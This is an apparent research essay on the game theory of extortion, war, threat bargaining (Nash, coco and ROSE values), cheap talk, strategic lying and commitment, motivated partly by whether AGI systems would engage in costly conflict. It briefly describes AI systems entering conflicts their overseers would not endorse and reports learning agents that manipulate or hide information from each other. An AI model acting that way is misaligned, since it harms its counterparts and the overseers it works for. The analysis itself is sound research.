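When the players care only about money, wrecking the shop leaves both worse off than an agreed payment would. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about war. Fighting harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement they both prefer, yet rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. His main explanations were that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, and that the sides may be unable to commit to a settlement.

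Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask this question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities. They call a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred another possible outcome, and they argue that high capability may not be enough to avoid such conflicts. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) adds that a system that tries to do what its overseers want might still enter a conflict they would not endorse. It might lack the abilities that cooperation requires, or misunderstand what its overseers would want there.

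Private information can lead to an attack even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one shopkeeper in five has little stock and would lose only 30, while the others would each lose 100. The extortionist can't tell them apart and has bound himself to attack anyone who refuses. If he demands slightly less than 30, they all pay. If he demands slightly less than 100, four out of five pay and he attacks the fifth, which gives him about 78 on average. So he makes the larger demand and wrecks one shop in five. A shopkeeper with little stock would pay 25 to avoid this, and the extortionist would be better off accepting. But he can't offer a discount to everyone who claims to have little stock, because they would all claim it.

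A lack of commitment can cause an attack even when the players know everything about each other. At a spite weight of 0.5, for example, there are payments that both would prefer to an attack. But if the extortionist can't commit to stopping once he is paid, the target won't pay, and the extortionist will attack.

Slantchev describes the same inability to promise restraint in July 1914. A partial Russian mobilisation would have threatened only Austria-Hungary, but railway timetables would have prevented Russia from expanding it into a full one, leaving Russia exposed to Germany. Russia could not rely on Germany not to exploit that weakness, so it mobilised fully. Germany feared that France would attack while the German army was in the east. It planned to defeat France first, which required seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising. Each government had reason to act before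 the others were ready, whatever it thought of their intentions.

Players can also make commitments that prove incompatible. In Slantchev's crisis, one state could win by burning its bridges. Suppose instead that both states can do so, and each must choose before seeing what the other has done. If only one burns its bridges, the other backs down. If both do, there is war. If neither does, they play the original game, in which the chance of war is 4 per cent. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each burns its bridges about 23 per cent of the time. The chance of war nearly doubles, to 7.7 per cent, and each state's expected payoff falls from −0.2 to about −0.38.

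*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a similar problem in which several extortionists threaten the same victim. Each might try to outbid the others with a worse threat. She couldn't satisfy all of them, so some might have to carry out their threats. According to the page, such contests would probably be uncommon, because a victim facing so many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

### Spite as a cause of conflict

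Clifton and colleagues distinguish these failures from conflicts that people would count as a loss but the AI systems involved would not. Spiteful preferences can produce the second kind. When the extortionist and the shopkeeper are both completely spiteful, no payment is acceptable to both, so better information wouldn't prevent the attack.

Less extreme spite leaves room for a deal, but the players need more accurate information to find it. Suppose the extortionist believes that an attack would cost the shopkeeper 100, when it would really cost her 90. He demands 45. If neither is spiteful, his error doesn't matter, because she would rather lose 45 than 90. At β = 0.9, however, both prefer a payment to an attack only if the payment is between 42.1 and 47.9 when the harm is 100, or between 37.4 and 42.6 when it is 90. His demand is sensible given what he believes, but it is more than she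 will pay, so she refuses and he wrecks the shop.

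## Bargaining when each side chooses its threat

So far, the extortionist has named a price and the shopkeeper could only accept or refuse. Real targets also haggle, and many can harm the extortionist in return. John Nash analysed this kind of bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where both players choose threats before they negotiate.

### Nash's model

Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, summarise the model in four stages:

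1. Each player chooses a threat, which he will be forced to carry out if they fail to agree.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each player demands a certain payoff.
4. If some outcome satisfies both demands, each gets what he demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

If the players fail to agree, both carry out their threats, and the resulting payoffs are the disagreement point. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, because if one player demands a given share, the other can do no better than ask for the rest. Nash argued for the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If they can pay each other in money that both value at its face amount, that agreement splits the total gain equally.

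Suppose the extortionist threatens to wreck the shop and the shopkeeper has no threat of her own. The disagreement point is −10 for him and −100 for her, so they save 110 between them if he leaves the shop alone. Each should end up 55 better off than at the disagreement point, so she pays him 45.

In Schelling's account, the extortionist commits to attacking unless the shopkeeper meets one particular demand, so he can ask for almost 100 and keep nearly all of the saving. In Nash's model, he commits to attacking only if they fail to reach any agreement, so he needs an agreement too, since he will lose 10 without one. If the shopkeeper could then make a final offer, she could charge him almost 10 to release him from his own threat. The payment of 45 is halfway between his receiving 100 and his paying 10.

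Which account fits better depends on what the players can commit to. An extortionist who can commit to a price as well as to an attack would do better with Schelling's kind of threat. Nash's model fits better when neither player can make a final offer before the other does.

### Why the players threaten as if the game were zero-sum

Let π₁ and π₂ be the payoffs at the disagreement point, and let s be the largest total payoff the players could achieve together. Player 1 gets his disagreement payoff plus half the gain from agreeing:

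π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Player 2 gets ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). The threats therefore matter only through the *difference* between the disagreement payoffs, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain. Player 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. Choosing threats is thus a zero-sum game, even if the players have a great deal in common in the original game. By the minimax theorem it has a single value, d, so the final payoffs are

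(s + d)/2 for player 1 and (s − d)/2 for player 2.

In the shop, s is 0, because payments only transfer money between the two sides and an attack destroys it. The difference in payoffs is 0 if the extortionist does nothing and −10 − (−100), or 90, if he attacks. So d is 90, and he gets 45.

He chooses his threat as if he had a spite weight of 1, even if he cares only about his own money. He will risk 10 of his own to put 100 of hers at risk, because he expects them to reach an agreement.

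The shopkeeper would choose a threat in the same way. Suppose she could report him to the police, which would cost her 5 and him 50. If both carried out their threats, he would lose 60 and she would lose 105. The difference between their losses falls from 90 to 45, so she pays him only 22.5. If reporting him cost her 60 instead, the threat would weaken her position, so she would do better not to make it.

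Luce and Raiffa's phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me" is therefore the right test in this model. If wrecking the shop cost the extortionist 300, the difference after an attack would be −200, so he would make no threat and get nothing. Schelling's objection to this test assumed a fixed demand, but a target who can haggle can also exploit the threatener's fear of having to carry out his threat.

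An older approach missed this cost. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described a game by what each player could guarantee, and Lloyd Shapley built his first value for such games on their description. In the shop, the extortionist can guarantee himself 0 and the shopkeeper can guarantee herself −100. Splitting the rest equally gives him 50, whether an attack would cost him 10 or 300. This is a mistake because he can't both go home to protect himself and wreck the shop to hurt her. According to Kohlberg and Neyman, Shapley had doubts about the description because it does not distinguish a threat that damages only the target from one that damages both players.

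### What happens as preferences become more opposed

Now give both players the same spite weight, β. A payment of t raises the extortionist's utility by (1 + β)t and lowers the shopkeeper's by the same amount. Spite also multiplies the difference between their utilities after an attack by 1 + β, so d becomes 90(1 + β). The two effects cancel, and the payment is 45 for every β above −1 and up to 1. (At −1 their interests are identical, and a payment makes no difference to either of them.)

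But the players have less and less reason to agree as β rises. Each prefers the payment to the attack by 55(1 − β), which is 55 when neither is spiteful, 5.5 when β is 0.9, and zero when β is 1. When β is just below 1, a small cost of negotiating could prevent a deal.

Nash also assumes that agreements are binding, so even a spiteful extortionist has to leave the shop alone once he has been paid.

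The payment does change if only one of them is spiteful. A completely spiteful extortionist minds an attack less, so he would get 72.5 from a shopkeeper who cares only about money. If she were completely spiteful and he cared only about money, he would get 17.5. Sympathy has the opposite effect. If he had a β of −0.5 and she cared only about money, threatening her would weaken his position.

Tang and Xu find the same advantage when two players divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each player's payoff is a mixture of his own money and his lead over the other player, so β, the weight on his lead, is in effect a spite weight. They call the concern for the lead a distortion and conclude that the "more rational" player gets less. A player with a β of 0.5 gets about $67 against one with a β of 0. They also claim that no deal is possible if *either* player cares only about his lead.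 This contradicts their own formula, which gives such a player $75 and an opponent with no spite $25, a split that both prefer to no deal.

### Why several theories give the same answer

Alternatives to Nash's rule for dividing the gains from agreement include giving both players equal gains and giving each the same fraction of the most he could have hoped for. Raiffa in 1953, and Kalai and Rosenthal in 1978, combined rules like these with threats that the players choose. Kalai and Kalai report that these solutions coincide with Nash's when the players can pay each other. Each unit of money one player gains then costs the other one unit, so each rule becomes an equal split. A value that Reinhard Selten derived in his 1960 dissertation also coincides with these solutions.

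Kalai and Kalai call the common answer the *cooperative-competitive value*, or *coco value*. They obtain it by splitting the game into a common part and a competitive part. The players choose the best outcome of the common part, which is worth s/2 to each. One then pays the other according to the minimax value of the competitive part, which is d/2.

The resulting payment need not involve a threat to do harm. In their "sacrifice game", one player can do something that costs him $1 and is worth $3 to the other, and his only leverage is that he can decline. Here s is 2 and d is 0, so he does it in return for $2 and each ends up with $1.

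Information can also strengthen a player's position. In a version of the hot-dog example, two vendors have 40 potential customers at the airport and 100 at the beach. The first vendor makes $1 per customer and the second makes $2. Together they earn the most if the second goes to the beach and the first to the airport, but each can threaten to go to the beach whatever the other does. The coco value gives the first vendor $95 and the second $145. Suppose instead that the beach has 200 customers if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, both equally likely, and only the first vendor knows the forecast. The first vendor's value rises to $115, while the second's stays at $145.

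Kalai and Kalai also prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies six conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the players achieve the largest possible total.
- **Shift invariance:** giving a player a fixed sum in every outcome raises his value by that sum.
- **Monotonicity in actions:** a player never loses by having more options.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player who gets more than the other in every outcome has a value at least as high.
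- **Redundancy:** adding an option that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity in information:** a player never loses by knowing more.

The first five are enough if both players know the whole game. Adding a suitable constant to each player's payoffs makes both coco values zero. Player 1 then has a strategy that guarantees him at least as much as player 2 gets. Suppose player 2 gains a new option that pays both players zero, whatever player 1 does. The best total is still zero and player 2 can't lose from having the option, so player 1 can't gain from it. Removing all of player 1's options except that strategy can't help him either. He now always gets at least as much as player 2, and the best total is still zero, so his value is at least zero. His value in the original game must therefore also be at least zero. The same argument applies to player 2,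 so both values are zero.

These conditions describe what an arbitrator might want from a settlement. Kalai and Kalai say they are not trying to predict how people will bargain.

### Threats by groups

With more than two players, a threat may depend on who joins in. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, therefore consider every way of dividing the players into two sides. For any group S, let δ(S) be the minimax value of the zero-sum game in which S tries to maximise its own total payoff minus everyone else's, and the others try to minimise it. A group that leaves out at least one player has an *effective threat* if δ(S) is greater than zero. A player's value is then

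(1/n) × the sum, for k = 1 to n, of the average δ(S) over all groups of k players that include him.

With two players, this is Nash's (s + d)/2.

Suppose that four people each receive 1 if the first approves a project, and nothing if he vetoes it. Alone against the other three, he would veto, because approving would leave him 2 behind their total and vetoing would leave him level. His δ, the lead his side can secure over the other, is 0 on his own, 0 with one ally, 2 with two allies and 4 when everyone cooperates. His value is the average of these, 1.5. Without the veto, his δ on his own would be −2 and his value would be 1. So the veto is worth 0.5 to him, which comes out of the other three's shares.

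If there were only one other person, the official's veto would be worth nothing, because using it would hurt them both equally. With three others, it hurts them together three times as much as it hurts him. As the number of people grows, the value of his position approaches a quarter of everything the project produces. If the project needs approval from two such officials, their positions together are worth 42 per cent of the total. If either official's approval is enough, they are worth only 8.5 per cent, since each can undercut the other's threat.

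Punishing officials who refuse without good reason reduces the value of their veto. If an official expects a punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the veto's value is multiplied by (1 − c)². A punishment worth half the lost output would reduce it from 25 per cent of the total to about 6 per cent.

Kohlberg and Neyman show that their value is the only one that satisfies five conditions. Four are standard: the players achieve the largest possible total, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who affects nothing and receives nothing has a value of zero, and the value of two unrelated games is the sum of their separate values. The fifth, *balanced threats*, requires everyone to get the same amount if no group has an effective threat. They later showed that it is enough to require this only when the largest possible total is also zero.

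### The objection that nastier threats pay

Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the coco value rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If a player acquires a way to do harm that costs him nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, his coco value rises by $500. The hot-dog example doesn't show this problem, because each vendor would go to the beach for his own profit if they failed to agree.

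Diffractor blames the condition that a player never loses by having more options. If a driver's car has no steering wheel, other drivers will get out of his way. If he could steer, they might reasonably expect him to give way some of the time, so the extra option would make him worse off. Similarly, someone might pay to prevent a harm that another person can't help causing, but refuse to pay a person who could choose not to cause it.

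One remedy is to replace the threats with what each player would do for his own benefit if negotiations failed. The disagreement point would then be an equilibrium of the original game. But a game can have several equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. Tiny differences in preferences can also change the result greatly. Suppose the extortionist and the shopkeeper are equally spiteful. If β is just below 0.1, the extortionist would walk away if negotiations failed, so he gets nothing from the bargain. If β is just above 0.1, he would attack, so he gets 45.

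### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. Choose one player at random to go first. He commits to an action, expecting the other to respond in whatever way is best for herself.
2. He offers her just enough money to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest of the gain. He chooses the action that makes his own payoff from this as high as possible.
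3. She then proposes the best outcome in the whole game. She guarantees him what he would have got in step 2 and keeps everything else.
4. Each player's value is the average of what he gets by going first and by going second.

Suppose the second player's selfish response would give her 10, and the response with the highest joint payoff would give the two players 16 in total. The first player can keep the difference, 6. If he also destroys 100 of her payoff whatever she does, the figures become −90 and −84. The difference is still 6, so he gains nothing from a harm that doesn't depend on her response.

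In the shop, the extortionist can attack or not, and the shopkeeper can only pay him. The ROSE value gives the extortionist exactly what he could get by doing whatever he likes best. Diffractor proved that, for this simple kind of game, only the ROSE value meets a short list of conditions, including resistance to such harms. The table compares the payment under the three approaches.

| β | Chosen threats (coco value) | Equilibrium as disagreement point | ROSE value |
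|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 45 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 26.7 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 45 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The three approaches disagree most when the extortionist would attack only to carry out a threat. At β = 1 they agree, because he wants to attack anyway and a deal would create no gain to divide.

The ROSE value is much less resistant to *conditional* threats, as Diffractor acknowledges. Suppose the extortionist's possible actions include wrecking the shop only if the shopkeeper refuses to pay 40. He gets 40 if he goes first and commits to this plan, but nothing if she goes first and refuses, so his value is the average, 20, even when neither is spiteful. If he demands almost 100, his value is almost 50, which is more than the coco value gives him. It would still be almost 50 if wrecking the shop cost him 300, although the coco value would then give him nothing.

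So the ROSE value protects the shopkeeper completely only if the extortionist can't commit to the kind of plan that Schelling called a threat. Even if he can, increasing the harm beyond what is needed to make her pay gains him nothing more under the ROSE value, whereas his coco value keeps rising with the harm.

The method has other drawbacks: a player can end up worse off by gaining options, and it is harder to extend to larger groups. Diffractor's first version for many players could give someone less than he could guarantee himself alone, and fixing this required a more complicated procedure in which all the players move in a random order. When players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions, so they still have to bargain over which to use.

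### Whether a solution should ignore the power to threaten

Kohlberg and Neyman argue that a threat can matter in bargaining even if the threatener would never choose to carry it out. In one of their examples, the equilibrium gives a payoff of 1 to the first player and 5 to the second, but the first player could leave both with nothing. An analysis that looks only at equilibrium play ignores this option. Their value gives each player 3, because the first player can demand a share of what he can destroy.

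A commenter on Diffractor's post defended such threats in a similar way. Players can choose any policy, including carrying out a costly threat if negotiations fail, and that policy may serve them best because it leads to a better agreement. The commenter added that using an equilibrium as the disagreement point would encourage players to change their preferences before bargaining. In the shop example, the extortionist gets nothing if both players care only about money, but he could raise the payment to about 50 by giving himself a β just above 0.1. The commenter didn't consider this second argument very strong, because players may also have reasons to change or misreport their preferences when they choose their threats.

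Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, found problems with using either chosen threats or a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. He showed that bargaining from chosen threats can lead to outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, the second player gets 3 instead of 5, so she would rather not negotiate. But he also showed that with three or more players, there may be no stable agreement that improves on the equilibrium. Two players who cooperate may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point.

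Another suggestion in the comments on Diffractor's post was to use whatever would really happen if negotiations failed. This is hard to observe when players usually reach an agreement, but it identifies what the two sides disagree about. Harsanyi and Selten, quoted by Kalai and Kalai, distinguished *variable threats*, where each player can choose and commit to a form of retaliation, from *fixed threats*, where the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement. If the extortionist has bound himself to attack, a solution that gives him nothing ignores the fact that the shopkeeper's shop will be wrecked unless they agree. If he hasn't, and he cares only about money, he will walk away when she refuses, so the coco value overstates his bargaining power.

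## What messages can achieve between opponents

The extortionist knows whether he has bound himself to attack, but the shopkeeper may not. He can tell her that he has, but he could say the same thing if it were false. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk*, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the listener can't check it.

Schelling distinguished talk from *moves*, which change the game because the player gives something up, takes on a risk or narrows his later options. He counted an enforceable threat as a move, even though it consists of words. "Pay or I'll wreck the shop" is therefore a move, rather than talk, only if the extortionist will lose a deposit by backing down.

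The shopkeeper also needs evidence of the deposit. Some facts are hard to prove even for someone who badly wants to prove them. A prisoner under torture, for example, would struggle to prove that he doesn't know the secret. Schelling mentions a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that a government might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing a surprise attack.

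### Why an unsupported threat tells the target nothing

Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, study a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act. They prove that if the receiver has only two possible actions, talk can influence her only if both players prefer the first action in one situation and the second in another.

The extortionist's claim fails this test. If he is committed to his threat, both players would rather she paid 40 than lost the shop. If he isn't, she would rather refuse, but he still wants the money. He will therefore claim to be committed whether or not he is, so she learns nothing from the claim.

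### Talk in a zero-sum game

Cheap talk can't change the value of a two-player zero-sum game, for much the same reason that threats can't. The speaker can't gain by talking, because the listener can ignore his messages and play her minimax strategy. He can't lose by it either, because he can choose messages that don't depend on what he knows and play his own minimax strategy. This holds even if the players have private information, such as their own hands in a card game.

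However, the payoffs must add up to exactly a constant. Kamada and Siththaranjan give an example in which the two players always rank the receiver's three actions in opposite orders, yet both gain from talking. The sender knows how good a compromise the middle action would be. The sender's payoffs are listed first.

| Quality of the compromise | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (probability 1/4) | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
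| Fair (probability 1/2) | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Good (probability 1/4) | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

Without talk, each player gets 2 on average. Suppose the sender says "poor" when the compromise is poor, "good" when it is good, and tosses a coin to choose between the two words when the compromise is fair. If the receiver hears "good", she chooses the middle action. If she hears "poor", she tosses a coin to choose between left and right. Neither player can do better by changing only their own plan, and each gets 2.25 on average. (The paper gives 2.75, but that doesn't follow from its table.) Both players want to compromise only when the compromise is worth having, and talk lets them do that.

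### How much bias talk can survive

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of talk between people with different aims. Suppose an officer knows how many troops a position needs, and a minister decides how many to send. The need, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The minister wants to send exactly θ, but the officer always wants θ + b, where b is his *bias*. Each loses the square of the difference between the number sent and the number they wanted.

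If the minister believed every figure she heard, the officer would add b to it, so precise honesty can't last. Vague messages can. Suppose there are N messages, each covering a range of needs, and the minister responds to each by sending the midpoint of its range. An officer on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between their midpoints, so the number he wants must be halfway between them. If aᵢ is that boundary, and aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries on either side, then

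aᵢ + b = ½[(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2],

which simplifies to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length w, the lengths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. This total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For two messages, b must be below 1/4. With a larger bias, the minister learns nothing.

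At b = 0.1, at most two messages are possible. The officer says "few" when the need is below 0.3 and "many" when it is above, and the minister sends 0.15 or 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, the officer wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so either message suits the officer equally well. The minister's average loss falls from 0.083 without talk to 0.031, and the officer's falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

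At b = 0.3, talk is useless, even though the officer's and minister's interests are still far from completely opposed. The officer's average loss is 0.173 when the minister has to guess, but would be only 0.09 if she always knew the truth. He would therefore gladly commit in advance to reporting honestly. But once he knows the need, he wants to exaggerate it, and she knows this.

### Lying about intentions

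In 1944 the Allies pretended that they would invade France at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, uses this deception to study lies about what a player intends to do. The slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give these payoffs, exaggerated for clarity, with the Allies' first:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
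|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Calais was closer to England, so an undefended Calais was the better prize. In this zero-sum game, rational Allies would attack Calais 40 per cent of the time and rational Germans would defend it 60 per cent of the time. The Allies would get 0.2 on average whatever either side said, so neither side would gain by lying. When Crawford presented an early version of his work in 2001, he remarked that lying to enemies is hard to explain with standard methods because they assume that players' expectations are rational.

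His answer is that some players may be credulous. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the German commander believes whatever he hears, and the Allies announce an attack on Normandy. A credulous commander defends Normandy. A rational one can make up for this by defending Calais 86 per cent of the time, which brings the overall chance that Calais is defended back to 60 per cent. The Allies still get only 0.2, so the possibility that the commander is rational protects a credulous one.

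If the chance of a credulous commander is 50 per cent, this no longer works. Even if a rational commander always defends Calais, it will be undefended half the time. The Allies should announce Normandy and attack Calais, which gives them 0.5 on average. A rational commander expects this and defends Calais, but the Allies gain from the chance that he is credulous. With these payoffs, lying benefits the Allies when that chance exceeds 40 per cent.

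Crawford finds both patterns in his model. In some cases rational players exploit credulous ones without being fooled themselves, and in others their behaviour protects everyone. The simple version here explains why lying can help, but not why the Allies feigned an attack on Calais, because in this version their best lie is to feign an attack on Normandy.

### How talk can prevent an arms race

Talk is more useful between rivals who would both prefer peace but fear each other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains μ if the other doesn't build. A country that doesn't build loses d if the other does. Each country always wants the other to stay unarmed, but if its own cost is above μ, it would rather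 both stay unarmed than build alone.

Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, d is 12 and μ is only 0.01. Then just one country in a thousand has a cost below 0.01 and would build whatever the other did. But a country that thinks the other will build with probability p should build too if

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

If p is 0.1 per cent, the 0.22 per cent of countries with costs below 0.022 should build. That raises p to 0.22 per cent, so 0.36 per cent should build, and so on until they all do. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain, however small μ is, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of countries with costs below c.

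Now let each country first say "Dove" or "Hawk". The obvious arrangement, in which peaceful countries say Dove and aggressive ones say Hawk, doesn't help. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it still leads to a certain arms race. They found a less obvious equilibrium that does help, and solving their equations for these numbers gives:

| Type of country | Cost of building | Share | Says | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
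| Very tough | below 0.62 | 6.2% | Dove | always |
| Fairly tough | 0.62 to 0.77 | 1.5% | Hawk | unless the other also says Hawk |
| Normal | above 0.77 | 92.3% | Dove | only if the other says Hawk |

The chance that both countries build falls from 100 per cent to about 3 per cent. In about 85 per cent of cases neither builds, and in the remaining 12 per cent a very tough country builds and a normal one does not.

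Each type has its own reason for what it says:

- A very tough country will build anyway and wants the other to stay unarmed, so it pretends to be peaceful.
- A normal country says Dove because saying Hawk would start an arms race with almost anyone.
- A fairly tough country cares most about doing the same as the other side. Saying Hawk makes an arms race likely, but it then knows exactly what the other will do.

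Fear stops spreading because the fairly tough countries send honest messages. If both countries say Dove, each thinks there is a 6.3 per cent chance that the other is very tough and will build. That risk justifies building only if a country's own cost is below about 0.77, and no normal country's cost is that low.

As μ approaches zero, the chance of peace in this equilibrium approaches 100 per cent. In another equilibrium, the countries ignore each other's messages and the arms race is certain again. Normal countries also have to accept that some of those who say Dove are lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who didn't intend to keep the naval agreement he signed in 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one.

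Spite would undermine this arrangement. A country with a spite weight of β gets an extra βd when it arms and the other doesn't, because it enjoys the other's loss. With the numbers above, a country whose cost is 5 would arm regardless of what the other did if β were above about 0.42. If β were above 0.83, every country would, and talk would achieve nothing.

### A reputation for honesty

The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that governments can make verbal threats believable by avoiding bluffs. A government caught bluffing finds it harder to convince others in later disputes, so it may prefer to give way openly on a minor issue. Giving way might damage its reputation for carrying out attacks, but not its reputation for honesty if it never claimed it would fight.

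To see when honesty is worthwhile, suppose an extortionist faces many shopkeepers, one after another. In a quarter of cases he wants to attack if he isn't paid, because he would gain 5, but the shopkeepers can't tell which cases these are. If they trust his word, four in five pay 40 when he says he will attack, and the fifth refuses out of stubbornness. If they don't trust him, they all refuse.

The shopkeepers' trust earns him an extra 7 per shop on average, because a quarter of the time it gives him an 80 per cent chance of getting 40 instead of 5. A bluff brings in 32 on average, but one shopkeeper in five refuses and exposes it. He should therefore stay honest only if he expects to meet at least 23 more shopkeepers. If half of them refused out of stubbornness, he would need to expect only ten more, because they would expose his bluffs more often.

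Between completely opposed players, who have no use for threats, such a reputation would be worthless.

A reputation can also serve as a commitment to a rule about what to say. Kamada and Siththaranjan show that a sender who can commit to such a rule never does worse than with cheap talk. In one of their examples, the players in every situation disagree about the best action, and commitment raises the sender's average payoff from 0.5 to 1.

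### Learning agents with conflicting aims

In the models so far, players already understand each other's messages. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested whether AI agents with conflicting aims could develop a way to communicate. They trained pairs of small neural networks by trial and error. The sender saw a target on a circle and sent one symbol, which had no meaning at the start. The receiver saw only the symbol and chose a point on the circle. The receiver's target was b degrees from the sender's, and each network's loss was the number of degrees between the chosen point and its own target.

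At b = 0° the networks had the same target. At 180° the game was constant-sum, because every degree closer to one target was a degree further from the other. A receiver that learned nothing from the symbol could only guess, which gave each network an average error of 90°, for a total of 180°.

For each of seven values of b, the researchers tried 100 training set-ups and ran each one five times. In the best set-up for each value, the networks communicated less as b increased. When b was 120° or more, they communicated almost nothing, although at 120° a point halfway between their targets would still have been only 60° from each. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, communication broke down well before the players' interests were completely opposed. Because these were the best of 100 set-ups, the results indicate what such networks can learn rather than what they usually learn.

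Total loss can be low even when only one network benefits. When the sender used a continuous number instead of a symbol, the receiver often found its own target almost exactly, even at 120° and 150°. The sender then lost more than the 90° it would have lost if the receiver had guessed. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this *manipulation* and reserve "communication" for exchanges that benefit both sides. A small change to how the sender produced its numbers made the losses much more even, so the manipulation was partly due to the training method.

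Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a result by Elliott Wagner that players who keep adjusting their behaviour without settling down can transmit some information even in a zero-sum game. This is consistent with the argument that talk can't change the value of such a game, because that argument is about what players can guarantee with their best strategies.

In another experiment, two agents took turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. The agent that moved first took most of the value when neither could see the other's proposals. When the researchers let each agent choose how much of its proposals to reveal, the first mover hid everything and the other tried to communicate. The researchers then changed the rules so that a deal required both agents to make the same proposal. Both now did badly without communication and learned to use messages that benefited them both.

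### When it pays to be unreachable

A target may be able to avoid a threat by making sure it can't reach her. Schelling's example is Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, in which Angelo plans to execute a prisoner. He has no reason to torture the man until the man's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo can then threaten to torture her brother unless she sleeps with Angelo. She would have been better off if Angelo had never known who she was or how to reach her.

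Being unreachable protects a shopkeeper from an extortionist only if he knows that his messages can't reach her. If he knows, he gains nothing by committing himself to an attack, so she loses nothing. If he doesn't know, he may commit himself, receive no payment and wreck the shop. Suppose he would certainly commit himself if he didn't know, losing the shop would cost her 100, and she would pay 40 if his demand reached her. Being unreachable is then better for her only if the chance that he knows is above 60 per cent. Schelling argued that soldiers facing a riot should be visibly impassive and catch nobody's eye, so that the crowd can see that its threats aren't getting through.

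Being unreachable protects a target from threats but not from someone who wants to attack anyway. If an extortionist is spiteful enough to prefer attacking to walking away, a shopkeeper who can't hear from him loses her chance to pay him for a binding promise not to attack. So the more opposed the two sides' preferences are, the more reason a target has to stay reachable, up to the point where no payment would suit both sides.

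Sometimes the sender would be better off unable to communicate. Kamada and Siththaranjan give an example in which he gets 1 on average if he can't communicate, but about −32 in one equilibrium if he can. In one situation he badly needs the receiver to choose a compromise, but she takes any message he sends as evidence in favor of one of two other actions, both disastrous for him, so she doesn't choose the compromise.

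A target can also benefit from being unable to prove that she has complied. Schelling points out that a secret ballot protects voters only if secrecy is compulsory. If a voter could show how she had voted, someone could threaten to punish her unless she did. When nobody can check her vote, the risk of punishment is the same however she votes, so a threat gives her no reason to change it.

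## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat or to give in to one

Suppose the extortionist has no deposit to lose and no henchman to do the wrecking, so only his intention backs the threat. Shopkeepers can tell whether the intention is sincere. If it is, four in five pay the 45 he demands and one in five refuses. Forming the intention is then worth 34 to him on average (0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 10), so he has good reason to form it. But once a shopkeeper has refused, wrecking her shop costs him 10 and gains him nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether he should do it. The shopkeeper faces a similar question, because refusing may be a good policy even when paying would be cheaper.

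### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

In a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would carry out such a threat. Applied to the shop, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to adopt whichever plan has the best expected result, among the plans one is able to adopt.
2. The extortionist's best plan includes a sincere intention to attack after a refusal, and he can't sincerely intend to attack while planning to change his mind.
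3. If it was rational to adopt a plan, and nothing has happened that he didn't allow for, it is rational to carry it out.
4. He allowed for a refusal, so he should attack.

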